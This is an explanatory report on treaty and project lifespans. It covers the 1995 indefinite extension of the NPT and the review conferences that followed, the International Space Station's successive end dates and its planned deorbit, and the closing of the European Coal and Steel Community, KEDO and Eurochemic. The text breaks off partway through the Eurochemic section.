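Graham told Dhanapala that the United States would be "happy to win by one vote". Dhanapala thought a narrow victory would harm the treaty. The NPT treats its members unequally, so it depends heavily on their willingness to accept it as legitimate. A divided vote would have shown how many members did not want to be bound permanently, and any of them could still withdraw. Lawyers in the German foreign ministry also worried that, because the members had not agreed on the voting rule, someone might later challenge the legality of a decision made by vote.

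Dhanapala consulted privately with 25 states, including the five nuclear powers, South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt. He asked South Africa to turn its proposal into two documents, one on principles and one on reviews. On 8 May he persuaded the conference to postpone its decision for 48 hours.

Dhanapala's draft of 7 May had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some states objected because they would agree that a majority existed but not that they belonged to it, so Dhanapala removed the two words. Under the United Nations' *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension". Opponents could let this pass without endorsing a permanent treaty, because Canada's list of co-sponsors had already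 shown that the majority existed.

Egypt had concluded that it could not stop indefinite extension, and supporters of extension could have won a vote without Egypt's support. But Dhanapala was trying to avoid a vote, and a single demand for one would undo his work, so states willing to make that demand gained power. On 9 May, Egypt and other Arab states introduced a resolution that called on Israel, which had never joined the NPT, to do so. Egypt insisted that the conference either vote on both the resolution and the extension or adopt both without a vote.

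The United States would not accept a text that named Israel. Dhanapala obtained another day's delay, and the negotiators replaced the name with a call for all states in the region still outside the treaty to join it. The Arab states then refused to sponsor the weaker text, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it. The conference adopted the whole package on 11 May.

### What the non-nuclear states received

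| Text | What the members agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the review process | A review conference every five years, with longer preparatory meetings that discuss substance as well as procedure | Political |
| Principles and objectives | A test-ban treaty by the end of 1996; early talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons; "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | Political |
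| Extension of the treaty | The NPT continues indefinitely | Legally binding |
| Resolution on the Middle East | Work towards a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction; all states in the region to join the NPT and accept inspections | Political, and separate from the three decisions |

Dhanapala and Rydell insist that "politically binding" did not mean optional. But the extension would stand even if the nuclear powers broke every promise in the other texts. According to the oral history, the nuclear powers made sure the final document listed the three decisions on separate lines so that nobody could read the extension as conditional on the other two. Article VI also remained legally binding, but it set no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, and neither did the new principles.

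The non-nuclear states might have obtained more. The United States had been prepared to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but never had to offer it. The five nuclear powers might not all have agreed, however. Britain and France had resisted a binding guarantee, and China would not change its position in the talks among the five.

### What became of the promises

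Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as promised. It has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. France and China both tested weapons soon after the 1995 conference, but declared testing by the five nuclear powers has long since stopped, and all five have said they are refraining from tests. The United States now alleges that China secretly carried out a test in 2020.

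The talks on fissile material have produced no treaty. States disagreed in 1995 about whether a ban should cover existing stocks as well as new production, and that dispute continued to block progress. The Middle East also has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Israel is still outside the NPT.

The record on arsenals is better. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025 (cited in Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). That is far fewer than in 1995, but much of the reduction followed from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so the 1995 principles can account for only part of it. Some states are now adding weapons, and no treaty has limited American and Russian forces since New START lapsed.

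The stronger review process was supposed to hold states to these promises, but they have agreed on a substantive final document at only two of the six review conferences since 1995.

| Conference | Agreed document | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Members adopted thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Members spent much of the conference disputing its agenda |
| 2010 | Yes | Members adopted an action plan and called for a 2012 meeting on the Middle East zone, which never took place |
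| 2015 | No | The United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. That would be difficult for the Arab states, which agreed to make the treaty permanent partly in return for the Middle East resolution. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts some of the blame for the latest failure on the nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks on disarmament.

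### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to leave more time for negotiation. The first version had 13 pages, and the fifth and last had eight.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a major obstacle was a sentence stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under international inspection. On 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus. He never submitted the draft for adoption, so no state formally blocked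 it.

The draft would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). A dispute mainly about Iran blocked it, so the members did not jointly repeat the 1995 promises, although the earlier decisions still stand.

States also argued directly about several of those promises. The United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft, but most other members resisted, and the last version stressed that the nuclear powers needed to ratify the treaty. Some delegates argued that the war had made a Middle East zone more urgent.

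The non-nuclear states did worse on disarmament. The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, Flatoff and Kimball report. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue". Geo News reported that it no longer directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Ireland complained on behalf of a group of six states that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. The group includes Egypt, Mexico and South Africa, which all helped to shape the 1995 bargain.

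Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The members did agree to hold the next review conference in 2031.

### What permanence gained and what it cost

Supporters of the 1995 decision can argue that three failed reviews have not put the treaty's legal force in doubt. In 2026 the members disagreed about a war, an occupied power station and several growing arsenals, but they did not need a majority vote to keep the ban on new nuclear states. The NPT has also grown from 178 parties to 191. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only member to have left and tested a nuclear weapon since 1995.

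This record does not prove that permanence was responsible. A 25-year extension would have kept the same prohibitions in force until 2020, and indefinite duration did not stop North Korea from leaving. Permanence added the assurance that no collective decision to end the treaty was coming, which mattered most to governments that might otherwise have prepared for a future without it.

Critics argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage for promises they could not enforce. Minty recalled that South Africa had wanted a world without nuclear weapons in about 20 years, or around 2015. Fahmy, an adviser to Egypt's foreign minister in 1995, said developing countries saw the NPT as good but not enough, and the conference as a chance to press for more.

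The voting rules support the critics. The nuclear powers needed 90 votes in 1995, so they had to court small states that they could usually ignore. The package replaced that vote with regular review conferences, which work by consensus, so any nuclear power can block a new commitment.

There was only one extension conference, so the non-nuclear states had a single chance to create later votes on the treaty's future. Indonesia's draft was the main attempt to use it. It is therefore less accurate to say that these states gave up a recurring power.

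### What rolling periods would have meant in 2020

Dhanapala had preferred automatic 25-year periods like those in Indonesia's draft. The first would have ended in 2020, when the members postponed their review conference because of the pandemic, and they did not meet until August 2022. Under that draft, the treaty would probably have continued without difficulty, because the next period required no vote. If each period had required a positive vote, the postponement could have reopened the argument about whether the NPT lapses when its members make no decision.

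If the members had been able to meet on time, stopping the treaty would have taken the votes of 96 of its 191 parties, and the nuclear powers would not have needed anyone's vote to keep it. Many states were dissatisfied, and in 2017, 122 of them had voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. But the preamble of that treaty describes the NPT as a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. Few of those states would have wanted to free their neighbours to build bombs, and the nuclear powers would have known it, so a threat to end the NPT would have been weak.

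A scheduled decision could still have helped by drawing presidents' attention. Fahmy said that Egypt left the preparatory meetings to its foreign ministry, while the question of indefinite extension went to President Hosni Mubarak. Graham remembered that the White House paid little attention to his work until early 1995, when a newspaper article warned that the United States was not ready for the conference. A vote in 2020 might have produced a similar effort to win over doubtful governments, and perhaps some new promises. Those promises could have gone unfulfilled too, but the non-nuclear states would have had another vote in 2045.

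## The International Space Station and its repeated extensions

The NPT's members made their treaty permanent with a single decision. The agreement governing the International Space Station (ISS) never had an end date, but the partners have extended the station's life three times since 2010 and have begun discussing a fourth extension. Each government decides for itself whether to extend, usually in a budget or a national law.

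The station is a laboratory in orbit about 400 kilometres above the Earth. Its five partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments working through the European Space Agency (ESA). Each partner built parts of the station, and crews have lived aboard since November 2000.

### A permanent agreement with temporary funding

The partners signed their Intergovernmental Agreement in January 1998. Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the agreement. None of the agreement's 28 articles sets a fixed term, and Article 1 describes a "long-term" framework for a "permanently inhabited" station. The partners meet every three years under Article 24 to review their cooperation, but the agreement continues whatever they conclude.

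Under Article 28, a government can leave at any time by giving the United States, the depositary, at least one year's written notice. The partners must then try to agree on the terms of its departure before the year is up. The partners' mutual waiver of most claims for damage, their liability to other countries, and their duty to protect technical data they have received all continue after a withdrawal, and the agreement sets no end date for them.

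Canada, which built the station's robotic arm, has extra duties if it withdraws. It must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and must supply any drawings, software and spare parts the Americans request. The United States must pay adequate compensation for equipment that Canada transfers. Article 28 has no similar rule for Russia, although the station needs Russian engines to stay in orbit.

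The agreement also has no clause for ending it as a whole. If the partners bring the station down, the agreement will not lapse automatically. They could end it by consent, or one of them could rely on Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, which applies when an object indispensable to carrying out a treaty has permanently disappeared.

Other things limit the station's life, starting with money. NASA, the American space agency, has a memorandum with each of the other agencies that ranks below the treaty, and more detailed arrangements rank below the memoranda. The space agencies began the project with memoranda alone. According to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014), governments added a treaty partly because each partner would have to spend billions, which required a multi-year commitment by the state.

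The treaty makes that commitment only weakly. Article 15 makes each partner's financial obligations subject to that partner's funding procedures and "the availability of appropriated funds". A partner must make its best efforts to obtain the money and must consult the others if it has trouble doing so. If its parliament still refuses, the partner can stop paying without breaking the agreement. The treaty therefore stays in force without renewal, but parliaments must repeatedly approve the money that keeps the station running.

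Wear on the station's structure also limits how long the station can keep operating. Crews can replace pumps, batteries and computers, but not the main structure of the modules. Every docking stresses that structure, as do the temperature changes when the station passes in and out of sunlight on each orbit. Before an extension, both American and Russian engineers have to calculate whether the structure can withstand more years of this stress.

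### Six end dates

The first end date came from American budget plans. In the mid-2000s, NASA planned no funding for the station after 2015 and expected to bring it down soon afterwards. In 2008 Congress told NASA to do nothing that would rule out using the station after 2015, and in 2010 it extended American operations to at least 2020. The 2024 date that The Moscow Times gives as the original target came from a later extension.

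| End date | Who committed to it | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 or 2016 | United States | NASA budget plans of the mid-2000s |
| 2020 | Russia | Government approval, by September 2010 |
| | Japan | Decision by the government's space policy headquarters, August 2010, to continue from 2016 |
| | United States | NASA Authorization Act, October 2010 |
| | Europe | Decision by ESA members, March 2011 |
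| | Canada | Government announcement, February 2012 |
| 2024 | United States | White House announcement, January 2014; Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, November 2015 |
| | Russia | Planning decision by its space agency, February 2015 |
| | Canada | Federal budget, April 2015 |
| | Japan | Agreement with the United States, December 2015 |
| | Europe | Meeting of ESA ministers, December 2016 |
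| 2028 | Russia | Confirmation to NASA, April 2023 |
| 2030 | United States | White House announcement, December 2021; CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 |
| | Japan | Government announcement, November 2022 |
| | Europe | Funding from ESA ministers, November 2022 |
| | Canada | Federal budget, March 2023 |
| | Russia | Announcement after talks with NASA, July 2026 |
| 2032 | Nobody yet | Bill in the U.S. Senate; talks between Russia and its partners |

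The partners never amended the treaty to adopt any of these dates. The American statutes also set a minimum, making it national policy to use the station until "at least" a given day. If that day passed without a new law, NASA could keep using the station as long as Congress funded it.

Because each partner decides separately how long to stay, their end dates can differ for years. The White House announced 2024 as its end date almost three years before the European ministers did. From April 2023 to July 2026, Russia was committed only to 2028 and the other four partners to 2030. If Russia had left in 2028, the others would have had to run the station for two years without the partner that had always done most of the work to keep it in orbit.

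### Russia's threats to leave

On 26 July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yuri Borisov, the new head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told Vladimir Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". News reports around the world treated this as a withdrawal. NASA replied that it had received no formal notice, so the one-year notice period under Article 28 had not begun.

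Borisov's statement was also less new than it sounded. In February 2015, Roscosmos planned to use the station until about 2024 and then build a Russian one. Although Borisov had said Russia would leave "after 2024," Russian officials soon indicated to NASA that they wanted to stay until their own station was ready, which they then expected in 2028. In April 2023, Russia formally confirmed that it would stay through 2028.

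In August 2025 Borisov's successor, Dmitry Bakanov, still said that he and American officials had agreed to operate the station only until 2028 and then begin taking it out of orbit. On 14 July 2026 he announced that Russia and the United States would run it together through 2030, The Moscow Times reported. He made the announcement after a Russian rocket had carried two Russians and an American to the station from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, where NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had travelled for the launch. The office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said the two countries had also worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030.

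The July agreement aligned Russia's end date with the other partners' but did not change when the whole station was due to close. On 28 October, Manturov told the upper house of the Russian parliament that Russia was discussing with its partners whether operations could continue until 2032. He added that Russia still planned to start deploying its own station in 2028, according to *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

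Manturov may not have meant two more years of normal work. Vučetić (2026), in *ISS bi mogao ostati u orbiti do 2032*, points out that current plans already allow one or two years after 2030 to prepare the station and remove it from orbit. Manturov did not specify whether his 2032 date included that final phase. If it did, he was describing roughly the existing schedule.

### The American bill to extend the station to 2032

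The NASA Authorization Act of 2026 is not law, although some news outlets reported in March that it was. The Turkish site Ensonhaber, for example, wrote in *Uluslararası Uzay İstasyonu'nun görev süresi 2032 yılına kadar uzatıldı* (2026) that Congress had approved the act and officially extended the station's life.

On 4 March, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a NASA authorization bill that would require the agency to operate the station until 2032, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). A House committee had approved a different bill a month earlier, as SpacePolicyOnline's *House Committee Approves New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026) reported. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president.

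Neither bill had passed its full chamber by 21 October, according to *Space in the 2026 elections* (Kiraly, 2026). Congress then had barely 20 working days left, and any bill that has not become law when the session ends on 3 January must start again in the next one. Supporters could still attach either bill to one that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. But The Planetary Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for space exploration, expected congressional leaders to spend the remaining days on other business, such as confirming judges (*The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, 2026).

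The bill would not fund the extra years even if Congress passed it, because an authorization act only sets policy and recommends spending. Congress provides the money in separate appropriations. NASA was working under a stopgap budget due to end on 11 December 2026, and according to the newsletter, the agency's full 2027 budget would probably have to wait for the new Congress.

### Why the partners kept extending

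The partners designed the station so that neither its American nor its Russian half could easily work alone. The American solar panels produce most of the electricity, and American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointed in the right direction. Russian engines turn the station when the gyroscopes cannot, and raise its orbit, which slowly sinks because the thin air at that height slows the station. A partner leaving with its modules would have to separate systems built to operate together.

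The United States has reduced its dependence on Russian engines. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and SpaceX's Dragon did the same in 2024 and 2025. These ships are a partial substitute, though NASA has not yet had to run the station without the Russian engines for long.

Past spending also influenced the decision. The station has cost its partners more than $100 billion in total by common estimates, and politicians do not like to discard something so expensive. Closing the station would not recover that money, so past spending alone is a poor reason to continue. A better reason is that a government can get another year of research from the existing station without first paying to build a new one.

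The lack of a replacement has become the main argument in Washington for extending the ISS. NASA plans to rent space on company-owned stations rather than build another itself, but none of these is ready to take over. Senators fear that if the ISS closes first, China will be the only country with people in orbit. The Senate bill would therefore require the ISS and a fully operational commercial station to run side by side for at least a year (Tribou, 2026, *Congress' updated NASA directive seeks to extend space station life to 2032*). For at least 180 days of that year, both would need full crews.

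### Leaks, old hardware and running costs

The oldest parts of the station have been in orbit since 1998. In 2021 Vladimir Solovyov, a senior engineer at the company that built the Russian modules, warned that most of the systems in the Russian segment were past their intended service life. Air has been leaking since 2019 from a small tunnel at the rear of Zvezda, a Russian module launched in 2000. Crews can close the hatch to that tunnel, but the station would lose a docking port if they had to keep it closed permanently.

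American and Russian engineers have disagreed for years about the cause of these leaks and how dangerous they are. In early June 2026, worsening leaks led NASA's astronauts to take shelter briefly (Turner, 2026, *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*). According to The Moscow Times, NASA also told them to prepare for a possible evacuation while it argued with Roscosmos over how to patch one of the leaks.

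Bakanov announced the extension to 2030 about six weeks later. The two agencies may have been satisfied with the repairs, or they may have thought that a brief scare was no reason to give up two years of operation. The incident is a stronger argument against an extension to 2032 than against one to 2030. Keeping the station open until commercial stations are ready assumes that it will last that long, and more money from Congress cannot reverse the aging of its metal hull. If the leaks got worse, the partners might have to close the station before any of these dates.

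NASA's inspector general has said the station costs the United States about $3 billion a year, including crew and cargo flights. That is around an eighth of the $25.3 billion that the bill would authorize for all of NASA in 2027, a figure from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act* (2026). At that rate, two more years would cost about $6 billion, before inflation or extra repairs.

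Congress has so far been willing to pay for the station. A 2025 budget law gave NASA an additional $10.08 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Megabill Includes Billions for Artemis, ISS, Moving A Space Shuttle*. The law set aside $1.25 billion of this for operating the station over several years. But NASA also needs money for a Moon base and for the companies building the station's replacements, and each year of operating the ISS leaves less for both.

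### Who could credibly threaten to leave

Russia made the most threats. In May 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said that Russia would reject an American request to use the station beyond 2020. Nine months later, Roscosmos planned to keep using the station until about 2024. In April 2022 Rogozin, by then the head of Roscosmos, said that normal cooperation would require an end to sanctions. Russia stayed in the program even though the sanctions were not lifted.

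These threats were hard to believe because Russia had rockets and trained crews but no other station for them to visit. In 2021 officials hoped to launch the first module of a Russian station in 2025, but by 2026 they were planning for 2028. The outcome without an extension would have been bad for the United States too, which explains why both sides kept cooperating on the ISS while they disagreed about almost everything else.

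Russia's position helped it in February 2022, when the United States tightened export controls but left room for cooperation on the station. Russia had gained more earlier, without threatening to leave, by controlling a service that NASA had to buy. From the last space shuttle flight in 2011 until SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020, NASA astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. The price of a seat rose from below $30 million in the mid-2000s to above $80 million.

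The United States had a more credible threat, because the station could not continue without its money, which the other partners could not have replaced. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed ending direct federal funding for the station after 2024. But members of Congress from both parties wanted to keep the station, and the proposal failed. Foreign governments had little reason to offer concessions to a president whom Congress was likely to overrule.

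Although Europe, Japan and Canada could not close the station, they could bargain over how they paid for it. Article 15 encourages partners to exchange goods and services instead of money. ESA covered part of its share of the operating costs by building the service module for Orion, NASA's spacecraft for flights to the Moon, which let it spend the money on European industry and gain a role in the next American programme. Canada could have disrupted the station by withdrawing the robotic arm, but Article 28 required it to keep the arm available to the United States.

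SpaceX may soon have more leverage than some of the partners. It flies NASA's crews to the station on its Falcon 9 rocket. The Planetary Society's November newsletter claims that the company is winding down Falcon 9 launches over the next few years and has little interest in selling launches on its larger Starship. If that is right, an extension to 2032 would depend on a supplier that is not a party to the agreement. Only its contracts with NASA would oblige SpaceX to keep flying, and NASA might have to pay much more to renew them.

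### The companies waiting to build successors

Congress has tended to act closer to the station's planned closure with each extension. It passed the 2010 law about five years ahead, the 2015 law almost five years ahead, and the 2022 law only two years ahead. The shorter notice was safe enough for the ISS, because almost everyone expected an extension. It was harder on companies such as Axiom Space, Blue Origin, Voyager Space and Vast, which have to raise money for their own stations years before they can open.

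An extension gives these companies more time to finish their stations and to practice on the ISS. Axiom has already flown four private crews there, and Vast plans its first visit in 2027. But NASA, the customer they most need, has less reason to rent space elsewhere while it has its own station. An investor who expects a commercial station to earn money from 2030 will want better terms if NASA might not move in until 2032.

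NASA made the problem worse by changing its plans. It had intended to invite bids for the next phase of commercial stations in 2025, but its acting administrator, Sean Duffy, then dropped the requirement for a permanent crew and asked instead for stations where four people could stay for a month at a time. The invitation stalled. In its bill, as Tribou quotes it, the Senate committee blames NASA's "repeatedly delayed" request for proposals and "shifting requirements" for uncertainty over financing, hiring and investment. The committee was defending a longer life for the ISS, so it had a reason to blame NASA, but the companies did have to plan without knowing what NASA would buy.

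The bill would require NASA to seek bids for two commercial stations immediately. Aviation Week's *NASA's Future In Low Earth Orbit Is Riding On Commercial Stations* (2026) reported in August that the United States was already moving ahead with plans for a privately owned replacement. A firm order would probably help the companies more than an extension, because it would give them a customer and a specification to show investors.

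The bill would also require NASA to keep the ISS until at least one of the companies was ready, so the closing date would depend on their progress. This protects against a gap in which no American is in orbit, but it also weakens the deadline, as Fearon suggested an easy extension does in trade talks. If the first commercial station slipped to 2033, Congress would have to choose between accepting a gap and keeping crews on a station whose oldest modules would be 35 years old.

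## What happens to shared property when a joint enterprise closes

The partners will one day have to dispose of the International Space Station, even if Congress keeps it open past 2030. The Vienna Convention does not settle who must take charge of a worn-out station or a contaminated factory, so that depends on the founding documents, what the members negotiate at the end, and often whose territory the property is on.

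### The International Space Station

The partners use the station together, but each owns the elements it provides, registers them as its own space objects and keeps legal jurisdiction over them (Articles 5 and 6 of the 1998 agreement, reproduced by the Government of Canada). *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) reports that the negotiators also considered treating the station as a single object. A partner can transfer a module to a new owner, but it must notify the others first and needs their consent if the new owner is outside the partnership.

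These rules make it clear who owns each part, but few parts are worth much alone. NASA's *International Space Station Deorbit Analysis Summary* (2024) explains that the modules cannot work as independent spacecraft. NASA asked American companies whether they wanted to reuse any hardware or take over the station, and received no feasible proposals. NASA attributed this to the station's age, complexity and many owners. It also lacks the rights to some engineering data needed to run the station, because the contractors kept those rights.

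The partners therefore have to divide a burden more than an asset. The station has a mass of about 430 tonnes and would fall to Earth within roughly one to two years if nobody raised its orbit. The 1998 agreement has no article on disposal. NASA's *The International Space Station Transition Plan* calls a safe descent "the shared responsibility of the five space agencies", which leaves open how much each should pay.

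The agreement also leaves open who would pay for an accident. The partners have waived claims against each other, but the waiver does not cover outsiders, such as someone whose house is hit by debris. Article 17 leaves the partners liable to those people's governments under a 1972 convention on damage by space objects, and they would consult on how to divide a claim only after receiving it.

An uncontrolled fall of the International Space Station would be unacceptable under American rules, which limit the chance of a casualty from a re-entering spacecraft to 1 in 10,000. An older estimate in a National Academies book put the chance of a casualty from an uncontrolled fall of the station at about 1 in 20. By that estimate, a planned descent with a 1 per cent chance of failure would carry a risk of 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. The chance of failure would have to be no more than 0.2 per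 cent to meet the limit.

NASA considered several ways to avoid dropping the station into the sea:

- **Dismantling it.** Assembly took 27 space shuttle flights and 161 spacewalks. Taking the station apart would need at least as many spacewalks, and no current spacecraft has a cargo bay like the shuttle's to bring the modules home.
- **Moving it to a higher orbit.** A controlled descent requires changing the station's speed by about 57 metres per second. An orbit that would last 100 years requires 120 to 140, and one that would last more than 10,000 years requires 760.
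- **Breaking it up in orbit.** This would create about 220 million pieces of debris at least a millimetre across, more than twice the number already circling the Earth.

Besides the fuel problem, a higher orbit would expose the station to more collisions with debris. At its present height of 415 kilometres, NASA expects debris to pierce or destroy it about once in 51 years. At 800 kilometres, where it could stay up for about 700 years, NASA expects such a collision more than once every four years. That rate would mean over 175 collisions in that time, though the station might not survive that many.

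NASA chose to bring the station down in a controlled descent into a remote part of the ocean. In June 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million, excluding launch, to build a U.S. Deorbit Vehicle (Space Daily, *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million*, 2026). Drag from the thin upper atmosphere will gradually lower the station's orbit, the crew will leave, and the vehicle will give the final push. Under current plans, this will happen in late 2030 or early 2031 (Wall, *NASA awards SpaceX $946 million for 3 more astronaut missions*, 2026).

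Russia once had a larger part in the plan. The end-of-life plan in NASA (2010) relied on Russian Progress cargo ships to help steer the station during its descent, and the partners later studied using up to three of them for the whole descent. They concluded that Progress did not leave enough margin for safety. But until the American vehicle arrives, Progress is the only alternative to an uncontrolled fall, and the partners will probably still use existing engines, including Russian ones, to lower the orbit before the final push. By paying for its own vehicle, the United States has reduced Russia's power to delay the final step, though Russia still has a role in the earlier ones.

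An amendment to the House committee's NASA bill would require NASA to look again at keeping the International Space Station, Cozzi reported in *US Congress forces NASA to review International Space Station decommissioning plan* (2026). The agency would have to study moving the station to a "safe orbital harbor" and storing it there, but the closing date would not change, according to *Lawmakers ask what it would take to "store" the International Space Station*. A Colorado company proposed in 2022 to recycle the station instead by melting parts of it down into rocket fuel, according to O'Callaghan in the magazine Aerospace America.

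A study of storage costs little, and the station's historical value is a fair reason to do one. But storage would only postpone disposal, since the station would still fall eventually. It would also leave five owners responsible for an empty station for centuries, although any of them could withdraw from the agreement and end its duty to help maintain the station.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

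The European Coal and Steel Community was much easier to close, because its main asset was money and its members all belonged to another organization that could take over its work. Six countries, including France and West Germany, created the Community to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Their treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 for a term of 50 years. By 2002 the Community had fifteen members, and they let the treaty expire.

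Very little stopped when the treaty lapsed. In 1967 the members had merged the Community's executive into the European Commission, which also ran the broader European Economic Community. The broader community's treaty had left coal and steel to the older treaty. When the older treaty expired, the general European rules on trade, competition and subsidies applied to coal and steel as they did to other industries.

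The Community had collected a levy from coal and steel producers and lent money to them. In its proposal for the winding-up, the European Commission (2000) expected the funds to total about €1.6 billion on the day the treaty expired. It planned to keep reserves covering all outstanding loans that no member state had guaranteed, so that creditors were protected before the money was put to any new use.

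The European Union's *Protocol On The Financial Consequences Of The Expiry Of The Treaty* assigned the Community's net worth, its assets minus its liabilities, to research for the coal and steel industries. The capital stays invested and the income pays for research projects. The members could have divided the money among themselves or returned it to the producers. Funding research avoided an argument over national shares and kept the benefit with the industries that had paid the levy.

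Even this well-planned handover nearly missed its deadline. The governments had attached the protocol to the Treaty of Nice, signed on 26 February 2001. Irish voters rejected that treaty in June, and it did not take effect until 1 February 2003, six months after the coal and steel treaty had lapsed. To cover the gap, the governments adopted a separate decision in February 2002 that put the Commission in charge of the money. They could do this easily because they agreed on where the money should go. If they had disagreed, the Community would have ended with €1.6 billion and no agreed rule for using it.

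Closing the accounts has taken far longer than the gap did. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/… amending Decision 2003/77/EC* (2021) still dealt with the assets of a Community "in liquidation" 19 years after it had ended. Low interest rates had cut the fund's income so much that there was barely enough for a yearly round of projects, according to European Sources Online's *Decision (EU) 2018/599 amending Decision 2003/76/EC* (2018).

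### KEDO's unfinished reactors

When the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) closed, much of its property was in North Korea, which refused to return it. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded KEDO in 1995 to carry out a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear power reactors, which KEDO would build at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast. According to KEDO's website, the supply agreement of December 1995 required KEDO to deliver reactors that met international safety standards, and North Korea would operate them. North Korea was to repay the cost over many years once the reactors were finished.

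KEDO hired the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), South Korea's state-controlled power company, to build the plant. KEDO suspended work in December 2003, after the nuclear deal had broken down, with the reactors about a third complete. The last workers left Kumho on 8 January 2006. On 31 May, according to KEDO, its board ended the project, blaming North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps it had promised.

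The workers had to leave behind equipment as well as the half-built plant. In December 2005 North Korea repeated that it would take ownership of the site and everything on it. KEDO maintained that the assets were still its lawful property and wanted the equipment back, as well as compensation for its investment, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. The two sides reached no agreement. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2005), also demanded that the United States compensate the country for the cancelled reactors.

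KEDO may well have had the better legal case, but it had no practical way to enforce its claim. No court could send officers to Kumho, and the governments behind KEDO had already stopped the fuel deliveries and construction they might have used as leverage.

The reactor parts that never reached North Korea were easier to deal with. At the time of the May decision, South Korea and Japan planned to write off their losses and keep important components, including the control room, according to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*. KEDO still owed money under its contract with KEPCO, which also had suppliers to pay. On 8 December 2006 the board approved a final settlement under which KEPCO would pay the liquidation costs, Yonhap's *ROK firm to liquidate KEDO assets* (2006) reported. In exchange, KEPCO received the project's equipment outside North Korea.

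This was a sensible trade. KEPCO already ran reactors of a similar design in South Korea, so it was more likely than any other party to be able to use or sell the parts. KEDO, which had no income of its own, could end its obligations without asking its members for more money. But KEPCO took the risk that the parts would sell for less than the claims cost to settle, and the governments did not recover most of what they had spent, commonly estimated at about $1.5 billion.

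### Eurochemic's plant and its waste

Eurochemic, a company that thirteen European governments set up under a convention signed in December 1957, left its host country, Belgium, with property that nobody wanted to take. Its plant at Mol-Dessel reprocessed used nuclear fuel, separating the uranium and plutonium from the waste. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, governments held shares in the company and industry could also take part. Between 1966 and 1974 the plant treated about 220 tonnes of fuel from the members' reactors.

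The plant could handle at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year and could not compete with the large national plants that some members were building. Eurochemic shut it down at the end of 1974, but more than 190 employees stayed to maintain it and keep it under permanent watch, according to Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that later took it over. Eurochemic also had to treat and store the radioactive waste the plant had produced.

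The members and Belgium had different reasons to make a deal. Most members had no further use for the plant but were still paying to keep it safe. Belgium was considering whether to restart it for its own power stations, and knew that the waste would still be in Belgium if the company ran out of money. Delay could therefore hurt both sides, and the waste gave Belgium a strong reason to insist on clear terms before the other governments left.

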